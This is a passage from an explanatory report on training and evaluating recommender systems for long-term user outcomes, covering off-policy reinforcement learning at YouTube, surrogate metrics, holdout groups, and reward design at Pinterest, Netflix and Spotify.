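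The correct weight for a sequence of choices is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it is half as likely each time, the weight is about 0.001, so the first session counts about a million times as much as the second. Suppose the ratio at each step is 2 one third of the time and ½ otherwise, which averages 1, as it should. Then 10,000 logged sessions of ten steps are only about as informative as 170 sessions from the new policy.

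The usual remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias against items that the old ranker rarely showed. Suppose it showed B only 10 times in 1,000. If the new policy shows A and B equally often, B's unclipped weight is 50, and the weighted totals are again 100 for A and 135 for B. Clipping the weights at 20 reduces B's total to 54, so the update moves the policy towards A. In this example, training settles on showing B 27% of the time, although showing it every time would be better.

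Rare rewards make the noise worse. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) found that importance weights improved click predictions on a measure adjusted for how often items had appeared. The weights did not improve predictions of purchases, which were much rarer than clicks but are probably still more common than new habits.

### YouTube's Top-K correction

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues applied this approach to one of the YouTube models that pick candidate videos for a separate ranker to order. The policy chose among millions of videos. Several other recommenders had contributed to the logs without recording their probabilities, so Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the network to estimate β from what users had been shown.

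They kept only the ratio for the current choice, dropped the ratios for later ones, and ignored that a new policy would bring users into different states. This controls the noise, but the return attached to each video is then whatever followed under the old recommenders. That is a real limitation for a planning method, and it makes the method close to one-step policy improvement.

The Top-K correction deals with the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. Ordinary REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of the best video until it reaches 1, although a page with 16 places has room for others. If the system draws K times from the policy, a video with probability π(a) appears on the page with probability

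1 − (1 − π(a))ᴷ

Training on that probability multiplies the usual update by K(1 − π(a))ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, the multiplier is about 15.8 when π(a) is 0.001, 3.3 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.3. At 0.3 the video already has a 99.7% chance of appearing, so raising π(a) further would help little, and other good videos can gain probability instead. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's return doesn't depend on the others.

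Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with one item worth 10, another worth 9 and eight worth 1 each. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the best item. The top-2 version split it between the best two, roughly 60–40 judging by the chart in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

They then tested each change live:

- Using some randomly sampled recommendations as training data raised viewing time by 0.07%.
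- Importance weighting nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently picked videos. It raised the number of videos watched by 0.53% but did not significantly change viewing time.
- The Top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly lowered the number of videos watched.
- Relaxing the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 lowered viewing time by 0.52%, so at YouTube the bias from clipping was a price worth paying.

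Each successful version became the baseline for the next test, so the gains don't add up to a total.

These experiments are evidence for better ways of learning from old data, which might also help a ranker trained on immediate clicks. They don't show that a longer horizon helps, because both versions in each test used the same reward, which added up activity over 4 to 10 hours.

### Correcting for a whole session

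Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, restored some of the ratios that YouTube had dropped. They used Yambda-5B, a public log of five billion interactions with a music service, and treated each run of consecutive recommended tracks as a session. They assigned a reward of 1 to a like and up to 0.1 to listening, depending on how much of the track the person heard, and used a discount factor of 0.9.

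The weight on each choice was the product of up to ten ratios, one for that choice and the rest for the choices after it. This gives more credit to returns from sessions that the new policy could plausibly have produced. The product was capped at 0.5. The cap can be below 1 because the weights were also divided by their sum, so only their relative sizes matter. In effect, the correction reduces the weight of sessions that the new policy would be unlikely to produce, but never gives extra weight to the ones it would favour.

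They had no live users, so they estimated each policy's return with a "doubly robust" method. This method starts from a model's predictions of how users would respond and corrects them with reweighted outcomes from the log.

| Training method | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next track that the user liked or finished | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, no importance weights | 0.6130 |
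| REINFORCE, one ratio | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, ten ratios | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, fifteen ratios | 0.6295 |

Reinforcement learning without importance weights did worse than the better supervised method. With ten importance ratios it did 2% better, and most of that improvement came from the first ratio.

The evidence for even this gain is weak. The paper gives no margins of error. With the response model alone, the advantage over the better supervised method shrinks to 0.2%, and every new policy's estimated return is below the old system's actual return of 0.5855. With importance weights alone, the estimated return is 1.47, two and a half times the old system's, which is hard to believe. Matveev and colleagues say that offline estimates can't replace an A/B test, and plan to compare the two on a short-video platform.

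### Valuing a page one item at a time

A page adds another difficulty, because the action is a whole list and there are far too many lists to try. SlateQ, the method that Ie and colleagues developed, calculates the value of a page from the values of its items:

Q(page) = Σ (probability that the user picks item i from this page) × (value of item i once picked)

An item's value once a user picks it includes everything that follows. At γ = 0.9, a click on the match report is worth 1 and a click on the guitar lesson is worth 1 + 0.2 × 8.6 = 2.72. If a page contains both, and users pick the match report 20% of the time and the guitar lesson 10% of the time, the page is worth 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 2.72 = 0.47. The system can learn one value per item and reuse it on every page where the item might appear.

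The formula assumes that users pick at most one item at a time, and that only the item they pick affects their reward and their next state. The first assumption is reasonable for YouTube, where someone who returns to the homepage for a second video is making a new choice. The second is more doubtful, because a page of lurid thumbnails may put someone off the site even if they click on none of them, and SlateQ cannot record this effect.

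Sorting items by appeal times value can still miss the best page, because items compete for the same click. Suppose a page holds two items and users choose in proportion to appeal. One item has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, two others each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1, and leaving without a click has an appeal of 1. Sorting puts the first item on the page with one of the others, and that page is worth 0.65, while a page with the other two is worth 0.67. Ie and colleagues showed that a standard optimization method can find the best page exactly, but they used sorting in their live test because it is faster.

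In a simulation with three-item pages, SlateQ beat random recommendations by 6.3%. A method that learned a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible pages beat them by 2.2% and took about six times as long to train as SlateQ.

The live test ran for three weeks on YouTube's homepage. The test version kept the production ranker's features and network structure, and replaced only the estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. Sessions in the test group had significantly more engagement time throughout. Unlike the Top-K experiments, this test directly compared ranking for long-term engagement with ranking for immediate engagement. Ie and colleagues plot the gain over time but don't state an overall figure, so the test doesn't establish how large the benefit was. Because they measured engagement, it also doesn't establish whether users were happier.

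### Actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of value (the critic). After each recommendation, it adds the reward to the critic's value for the next state and compares the sum with the critic's value for the state before the recommendation. If the sum is higher, the result was better than expected, and the update makes that recommendation more likely. The actor doesn't have to wait for the full return, and its updates are less noisy than those of REINFORCE, but any error in the critic carries over to the actor.

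Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, used a large language model to choose categories of content and an actor-critic method to choose items within them. They trained it with proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. They report better long-term satisfaction than earlier methods, but only with simulated users. Chen and colleagues had rejected methods that limit policy updates for YouTube because its catalogue changes quickly and feedback is slow, so the policy sometimes has to change a lot before new data arrives.

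### How far ahead do these methods plan?

In theory, any of these methods can have a long horizon. In practice, researchers have used much shorter ones:

| Work | Horizon of the reward | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 to 10 hours | YouTube, live |
| Ie and colleagues | An undisclosed number of days | YouTube, live |
| Liu and Liu | One browsing session | Shopping feed, logs and live |
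| Matveev and colleagues | One listening session | Music logs |
| Xia and colleagues | One session | Simulated users |

Someone who takes two guitar lessons a week needs 15 weeks to complete 30 visits. SlateQ's updates link each visit to the next, so it could in principle pass value back over that period. But Ie and colleagues limited the horizon, and they note that very long horizons are often a problem for any reinforcement learning method.

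A method built for planning can also end up nearly myopic because of its discount factor. Pantea's (2022) bachelor's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested SlateQ and a whole-page method on simulated users, using a discount factor of 0.5. Each user had 500 units of time, and each item took about five. Higher-quality items gave back a little of that time, which lengthened sessions. SlateQ produced 9% to 14% more engagement than random recommendations, mainly by matching users' existing interests. Average quality stayed at about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the random recommender's.

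The discount factor of 0.5 is a plausible explanation. In this simulation, a good item adds time to the end of the session, perhaps 50 items later, but with that discount factor a reward ten steps away keeps only 0.1% of its value. The same family of methods did learn to recommend better items in the simulation by Ie and colleagues, which had no discounting. But Pantea tried no other discount factor, and engagement in the Delft simulation depended heavily on matching topics, which also favours the myopic choice.

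### Why many companies keep a supervised model

A company can get part of the benefit with a much simpler system by training its existing model to predict one more outcome, such as whether the user will return within a week, and adding that prediction to the weighted sum with its own weight. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest does something similar with predictions of later engagement.

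Predicting later rewards from logs is close to reinforcement learning. A model trained on the current ranker's logs to predict the later reward after showing a given item to a given user is estimating that ranker's Q-function over a fixed period. Sorting by the prediction is one step of policy improvement, and retraining on the new ranker's logs is another. SlateQ reuses most of a supervised system. Its training target is the immediate engagement plus the estimated value of the next page, and the rest of the logging, training and serving can stay the same.

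The supervised version avoids the parts of reinforcement learning that most often go wrong. It has no importance weights that can become extremely large, and the model doesn't learn from its own guesses about the next state. Engineers can check its predictions against what users later did, while judging a new policy from old logs requires the kind of estimates that disagreed widely in the music study. If the new term causes trouble, they can reduce its weight. Matveev and colleagues list sparse feedback, uncertainty about the reward, infrastructure and unreliable offline evaluation as the main obstacles to full reinforcement learning. They also point out that some recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranker's scores, so using reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a recommender optimizes for longer-term outcomes.

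The prediction assumes that the old ranker will keep making the later choices, so it undervalues lesson one if the old ranker never shows anyone lesson two. It can also misjudge an item's effect because of who saw it. If the old ranker showed guitar lessons mostly to people who visit every day, the lessons will appear to cause return visits unless the model's inputs include how often each person visits. Q-function methods have the same problem when they learn from logs.

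The supervised model also can't be trained until its labels are available. Training it to predict "returned within a week" requires data at least a week old, and "completed 30 lessons" requires data from 15 weeks ago, when the feed was full of items that nobody is looking at now.

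## What can stand in for an outcome that takes months to appear?

Late outcomes are also rare, and they depend on much besides the feed. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied two million people who seldom visited a large recommendation platform, which the Google researchers did not name. Five months later, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors. In a ten-month sample, people who became frequent visitors took a median of 14 weeks. Some did so within a month, while others visited more, then less, then more again.

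A ranker that learned only from this outcome would get about 23 successes per thousand people, each after months of recommendations. So companies look for a surrogate, an early proxy that helps them estimate an effect on the later outcome. They use surrogates to decide whether a new ranker has won an A/B test and to provide the reward that trains the ranker.

### How many users does a test need?

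A common rule of thumb for the size of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

where n is the number of users in each group. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. To do that, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups. The squared standard error is 2 × variance / n, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

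Suppose people visit an average of 10 times a month, with a standard deviation of 10. Detecting a 1% change, or 0.1 visits, requires 16 × 100 / 0.01 = 160,000 users in each group. Many improvements to a mature ranker are only about 0.1%, or 0.01 visits, and detecting a change that small requires 16 million users in each group.

Detecting a change in a rare outcome requires even more people. If 2.3% of occasional visitors become frequent ones, the variance is 0.023 × 0.977 = 0.0225. Detecting a 1% improvement, from 2.3% to 2.323%, takes about 6.8 million occasional visitors in each group.

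Short tests make this worse because they measure only the start of an effect. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about the problem. They report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, a one-week test measures about 15% of it, so it needs 45 times as many users as a test that could measure the whole effect. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and few teams can reserve millions of users for six months. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

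### The surrogate index

Medical researchers had this problem first. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, but doctors can measure a tumour within weeks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for such stand-ins. If S is the surrogate, Y the later outcome and W the treatment a person received, then

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Prentice's criterion requires that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. Suppose the surrogate is how many guitar lessons someone finishes in the first two weeks, and the outcome is whether they still visit after six months. Among people who finished three lessons, those with the new ranker must be as likely to stay as those with the old one. The criterion fails if the new ranker also annoys people in ways that don't affect how many lessons they finish. *Developing retinal biomarkers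 of neurological disease*, a medical review, describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic.

Several early measures together may come closer to meeting the criterion than one does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them in three steps:

1. Fit a model to historical data that predicts the later outcome from early behaviour and from what was known about each person beforehand.
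2. Run a short experiment and record the early behaviour of both groups.
3. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose that in the historical data, each extra click in the first week is associated with 0.02 more visits in month six, and each extra save with 0.3 more. A new ranker adds 0.5 clicks and 0.1 saves per person in the first week. The index estimates a gain of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.04 visits per person in month six, with three quarters of the gain coming from saves.

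The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Assignment to the two groups must be random, or as good as random. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relationship between early behaviour and the later outcome must also be the same in the historical data as in the experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. They proved that these assumptions cannot be tested when the historical data lacks the treatment and the experiment lacks the outcome, so checking them requires waiting for the outcome.

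Their own example of a failure is a clickbait advertisement. Suppose an index is fitted to data from informative advertisements, where clicks are correlated with purchases. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product, so the index predicts sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the seller's site to the index would reduce the error, because uninterested people leave quickly.

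Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of follow-up. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and fitted an index to data from three others. With six quarters of employment data, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's measured long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. An estimate from the index can be more precise than one from the real outcome because it leaves out the random events of the later years.

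A ranker is a harder case than a training course because users stay exposed to it. Two weeks of behaviour can't capture how the ranker will affect them in week 20. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives continued exposure as a reason the surrogacy assumption can fail in online experiments.

### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore had reason to hope that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. A randomized trial tested this in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first results, after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking either of two drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

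Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of result the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. A treatment can improve a surrogate but make the outcome worse, even when the two rise and fall together across people.

Here is an invented case for a feed, where half the users are keen and half are casual:

| | Clicks a week, old ranker | Still active after six months | Clicks a week, new ranker | Still active after six months |
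|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 10 | 80% | 11 | 77% |
| Casual users | 2 | 20% | 3 | 17% |
| Everyone | 6 | 50% | 7 | 47% |

Under the old ranker, users who click eight more times are 60 percentage points more likely to stay, or 7.5 points per click. The new ranker adds one click per person, so an index based on clicks forecasts that retention will rise from 50% to 57.5%, but it falls to 47%. Looking at the new ranker's users would not reveal the mistake, because those who click more are still much more likely to stay.

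The forecast was wrong for two reasons. Keenness makes people more likely both to click and to stay, so most of the correlation between the two is not an effect of clicking. The new ranker also drives some people away without reducing their clicks. If analysts could measure keenness and control for it, the forecast would change from a gain of 7.5 points to no change, which is closer but still misses the loss.

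Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe another way the paradox can arise, in which the treatment affects the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. Suppose half of a ranker's users are keen and half are casual. Keen users each make three more clicks and their retention doesn't change, while casual users each make one fewer click and their retention falls by 10 points. Average clicks then rise by one, even though average retention falls by 5 points.

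Platforms have good reason to expect hidden causes like keenness. For example, people with more free time click more this week and are also more likely to still be using the platform in six months. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment that varied the number of advertisements on Pandora, a music service. Observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign, even when they included many control variables.

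A biased forecast can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked this at Netflix. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of the tests. That is encouraging, but two months is not very long, and the decisions would often match anyway if most tests show no clear effect at either date. The workshop participants also found that it is often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same metric, by using a complicated index.

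*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is a more demanding test because the researchers used an index to choose whom to treat. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing directly by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, so the way early data is combined can evidently matter as much as having it.

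### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can use them to avoid the problem of keen and casual users. For each experiment, analysts record the effect on each early measure and the eventual effect on the outcome, then look for early effects that predicted late ones. Random assignment puts similar numbers of keen users in both groups, so keenness no longer explains most of the correlation. If past changes that raised clicks tended to lower retention, clicks would get a negative weight.

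An experiment's test and control groups are similar only on average. If a test changes nothing but its test group happens to have slightly more keen users, both clicks and retention will look a little higher in that group. Across hundreds of tests with tiny true effects, these chance differences bring back the misleading correlation between clicks and retention that the experiments were supposed to remove. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's users randomly in half, then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences in one half are independent of those in the other.

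*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's old A/B tests to find the best weighted combination of early measures. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, adds to the combination the outcome the company ultimately wants, such as retention (the "north star" in industry slang). In a small test, retention is so noisy that the decision should depend mostly on the proxy, but the measured effect on retention deserves more weight as the test grows. A poor proxy is a reason to run fewer, larger tests.

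Similar methods can set the weights in a ranker's scoring formula. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) trains a policy to choose the weights on clicks, shares and dwell time that maximize a long-term reward such as retention. X's developers could in principle find the weight on a copied link this way instead of choosing it by hand.

Few platforms have enough suitable experiments to learn an index from experiments alone. Such an index needs at least as many long tests as it has components, and teams usually stop a test early if the results are very bad, so serious harm is missing from the record. A surrogate that works for one type of change may fail for another. One workshop participant gave the example of using activity on day 7 to predict activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everybody a notification every seven days, but it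 would then no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60.

### Surrogates as rewards at Google and Netflix

When a surrogate is used only to evaluate tests, its errors affect the choice between two finished rankers. But a ranker trained with the surrogate as its reward learns to produce whatever raises that reward, including behaviour that was rare in the historical data.

To find rewards, Wang and colleagues divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods. They measured how varied each person's viewing was, how often they repeated items, how much of each item they watched, which topics they returned to, and how soon they came back to particular pages. A model then used the first four weeks to predict which occasional visitors would be frequent visitors at the end.

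The model scored 0.69, where 0.5 would be guessing. When the researchers grouped people by how many items they had watched at the start, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, which suggests that part of the original accuracy reflected how active people already were. The researchers chose two measures that stayed important across these groups, variety of topics and the time between homepage visits. They reasoned that a predictor that holds across different kinds of user is more likely to be a cause. This is a sensible filter, but free time could still explain both a varied history and more visits.

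They measured variety by entropy, which is low when someone watches one topic and high when viewing is spread evenly over many. The original reward for a watched item was then multiplied by

exp(5 × change in entropy)

Suppose someone has watched five guitar videos and five cooking videos. If the eleventh video is about astronomy, it raises the entropy by 0.24 and multiplies the reward by about 3.3. Another guitar video would multiply the reward by 0.98. The homepage used a cruder rule, which made an item's reward 11 times as large if the person watched it and soon came back to the homepage to watch something else properly.

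In live tests, the variety reward significantly improved a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and the gains grew as the tests continued. The homepage reward increased homepage visits, mainly among people who had rarely visited. Because the tests were randomized, differences in free time can't explain these gains. But the variety test measured long-term visits only through a proxy, and homepage visits are close to what the homepage reward was designed to increase.

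Netflix wants members to keep renewing, but *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes optimizing for retention alone as impractical. Netflix's ranker is a contextual bandit that maximizes a proxy reward for each recommendation. A simple version of this reward combines whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Engineers propose a new reward, train a ranker on it, run an A/B test on that ranker and repeat.

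Even these signals can take weeks. If someone has watched two episodes of a new series, Netflix doesn't yet know whether they will finish it, and waiting would leave the ranker out of date on the newest titles. So a second model predicts the missing feedback. If it predicts a 60% chance that the member will finish, the reward can count 0.6 of a completion until the real outcome is known. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to trying out new content, using a model that updates its prediction of the delayed reward as information arrives.

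Netflix's engineers often find that a better model gets a higher proxy reward offline but has a flat or negative effect in the A/B test. They usually blame the proxy and adjust it until the better model also improves the live results. A later section covers why stronger optimization can expose a weak proxy. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, objects that engineers can't tell offline which of two proxies is better, and that they mostly guess at what to build even though they can rigorously test a new ranker.

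### A thousand candidates at Pinterest

Pinterest tried to guess more systematically which signals could stand in for a later outcome. People use the site to collect images, or "pins", for projects such as a wedding or a new kitchen. Tapping a pin enlarges it (a "closeup") and shows related pins, which lead to more pins. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest screened about a thousand candidate signals for ones that preceded a lasting rise in activity.

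Pinterest studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. It used what they did on a given day to predict whether they would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, as about 4% were. The candidate stand-ins came from 174 basic measures of things like saves, clicks, searches and variety. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on held-out data, about as well as the Google model, but Pinterest's outcome covered two weeks of activity rather than five months.

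The most useful finding came from measuring the signals in two ways. The first compared a person's activity with their own past totals. The second divided the count of each action by the number of pins the person had seen, then subtracted their usual rate. Suppose someone normally sees 100 pins a day and clicks 6, but today sees 200 and clicks 10. Their clicks have increased, but their click rate has fallen from 6% to 5%.

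| Signal | Compared with the person's past totals | After controlling for pins seen |
|---|---|---|
| Pin clicks | Positive | Negative |
| Light activity across many topics | Positive | Negative |
| Variety of pins that led to related pins | Positive | Negative |
| Use of many parts of the site | Positive | Negative |
| Saves | Positive | Positive |
| Exploring related pins | Positive | Positive |
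| Deep activity across many topics | Positive | Positive |

The engineers concluded that clicks and light variety mostly reflect browsing a lot without much interest. That is plausible, but the reversal doesn't show that clicks drive people away. If people who see more pins are more likely to return, any action that increases more slowly than the number of pins seen can correlate negatively with returning once it is divided by that number.

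In a further analysis, people who saved and enlarged a pin on the home feed went on to view a feed an average of 7.80 more times, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. People whose sessions lasted longer than five minutes came back a median of 2.2 hours sooner than others. The engineers infer that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, faster returns and better retention, but they acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Someone planning a wedding will save more pins, stay longer and return sooner regardless of how the feed is ranked.

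They built three families of reward from these results:

- **Deeper sessions.** A pin earns credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, with a discount for each step.
- **Penalties for very short views.** A pin loses credit if the ranker expects the person to enlarge it, leave almost at once and do nothing useful afterwards.
- **New interests.** Training gives double weight to a pin that someone engages with if it is unlike all of their established interests.

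The first version of the penalty counted any closeup shorter than one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, so it would have looked successful in a short test. Longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among less active users, and that the home feed was taking activity from other parts of the site.

The engineers then looked at how view length related to later actions in each group. The chance of a useful action rose sharply at about one second among regular users and rose at about half a second among less active users, so a 0.7-second view was a bad sign only from a regular user. They lowered the threshold to half a second for less active users and adjusted the strength of the penalty. In a month-long test, trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups.

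Each reward produced small but statistically significant gains on the home feed:

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for very short views, after the repair | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The reward for deeper sessions also raised weekly active users by 0.1%. Adding it to the notification ranker raised weekly active users by 0.11%, and adding it to search increased the share of searches that led to a significant action by 0.25%.

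The number of weekly active users is the best evidence here, because the ranker was not directly rewarded for raising it. The number of successful sessions is weaker evidence. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, closeup, search or download, so a ranker trained to produce saves and downloads should raise the number even if nobody becomes more loyal. The engineers defend this metric by showing that it correlates with weekly activity, but clicks and retention were also correlated in the invented example. The tests also lasted only about a month, and the failure of the first penalty shows why that may not be long enough.

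### What longer tests have exposed

In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a Bing experiment in which a bug gave people very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per person rose by more than 30% because advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. If Bing had trained its ranker to raise either number, the training would have rewarded poor results.

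Queries per person is the number of queries per visit multiplied by the number of visits. Bad results raise queries per visit immediately, but visits fall more slowly because people take time to give up on a search engine. Bing later deliberately made its results worse to study this. Sigerson and colleagues recount that people put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

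Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found a similar delay with advertisements at Google (*Focusing on the Long-Term*, 2015). They showed one group of users more or worse advertisements than another for a period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. People who had seen poor advertisements had learned to ignore advertisements, and good ones had the opposite effect. The learning rose steeply and then levelled off, though on mobile phones it was still growing after many weeks.

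Suppose a site shows 20% more ads, and people eventually become 20% less likely to click on each one. Half of that decline happens in the first two months. A two-week test would show about 16% more revenue, but the site would eventually earn 4% less than before (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Google used its findings to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

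A short test would have led Facebook to reject a good change to its notifications. The company sent one group only the most relevant notifications and ran the experiment for more than a year. Time spent fell at first because people had fewer reminders to open the app. After a year, the group was spending more time on Facebook than the control group. People may pay more attention to notifications when most of them are worth reading, but the rise in time spent can't establish that this is the reason.

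Sigerson and colleagues give several more cases:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals from ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
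| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily active users up 7% | Still up, but by 2.5%, after more than a year |

Workshop participants agreed that effects rarely change sign as they do in the first two rows, and that the published record exaggerates the problem because reversals are interesting. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment with a significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction. But the workshop participants named changes to content quality or relevance as one of the exceptions. Two-week results are therefore more trustworthy for tests of button colours and page layouts than for tests of how much clickbait to put in a feed.

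### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who go without a change after everyone else gets it. A company might launch a new ranker but keep 1% of its users on the old one for a year. The comparison stays randomized, so it can reveal late effects without delaying the launch. Facebook found the two-year effect of its quality signals by withholding some of those signals from a random group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout".

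The holdout can be fairly small because it is compared with the rest of the site. When the comparison group is much larger, the holdout needs only 8 × variance / effect² users by the rule of thumb. If the standard deviation equals the mean, two million users are enough to detect a 0.2% change. Detecting a 0.1% change, about the size of Pinterest's gain in weekly active users, would take eight million.

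During a long holdout, some users go without an improvement for months, and engineers have to keep the old version working. So companies usually save long holdouts for their most important changes and learn less about the ordinary ones. According to Sigerson and colleagues, even a few long tests are valuable because nobody can validate a surrogate without them.

Holdouts can also mislead. Many of them withhold every change a team makes over a period, so a gain after a year may come from only one change out of ten. The old ranker may also change if it keeps retraining on data from the whole site, because it then learns from behaviour that the new ranker produced. Keeping the data separate avoids this, but a ranker trained on 1% of users has much less to learn from than one that serves everyone.

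The people in the experiment may not represent the people the company cares about. Most tests enrol users when they visit, so a two-week test includes nearly all the daily visitors but only some of those who come once a month. It leaves out anyone who had already stopped visiting, so it can't measure whether a better ranker would have brought them back.

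## Do rankers trained on later outcomes do better in live tests?

Rankers trained on later outcomes usually do better in the live tests that companies have published. The gains are mostly below 1% when the measure covers a whole app, and much larger when it covers one feature or one kind of content. Most of the tests changed the reward or the model as well as the time horizon, so it is often unclear how much of a gain came from the longer horizon.

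### Why Spotify models one habit at a time

Spotify's podcast recommender looks 60 days ahead. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes three obstacles to a horizon that long:

- **Measurement.** A single recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening, which varies greatly for other reasons. The researchers compare the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health.
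- **Attribution.** When someone becomes a regular listener to a show, the credit could go to the recommendation that introduced it, to a later reminder, or to a playlist they heard before either.
- **Coordination.** Separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each team optimizes its own part of the app for immediate responses.

Spotify's solution is to predict a person's future with one show instead of their total future listening. The system describes their relationship with the show by how often they have listened to it, using several running averages that cover shorter and longer periods. A listen today changes those averages, and a second model turns them into a forecast of later listening. The value of recommending the show is then

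(extra chance of a listen today) × (1 + extra days of listening later)

The extra chance is the probability of a listen with the recommendation minus the probability without it. The extra days are the days forecast if the person listens today minus the days forecast if they don't. So recommending a show that someone already plays every morning gets little credit.

For shows the person has never tried, Spotify could drop both subtractions. It picked shows for a holdback group but never displayed the recommendations, and those people were only about a tenth as likely to discover the show as people who saw them. The simplified score is

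(chance of a first listen) × (1 + expected days of later listening)

Spotify already had a model for the first part. For the second, it took people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier, counted the days they came back to it, and fitted a model that predicts this count from a listener's tastes. It used discoveries from anywhere in the app, which provided much more data than any single area of the app would have. A central team maintains this model, and other teams combine its predictions with their own short-term ones.

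This is the calculation that put the guitar lesson ahead of the match report, except that Spotify stops counting after 60 days.

The Spotify researchers found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Based on anecdotes, they suggest that people stay because they are devoted to a creator or because a show is unusually useful, such as a short news podcast on a specialized topic. It may be hard to tell either from a title and cover image.

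### From one banner to all podcast listening

Spotify first tested the score on a home-page banner. In each of 12 markets, editors picked 3 to 74 exclusive shows, and for a week the banner recommended one of them to each user. The control group saw the show they were most likely to try, and the main test group saw the show with the highest combined score. Spotify then tracked listening for 60 days.

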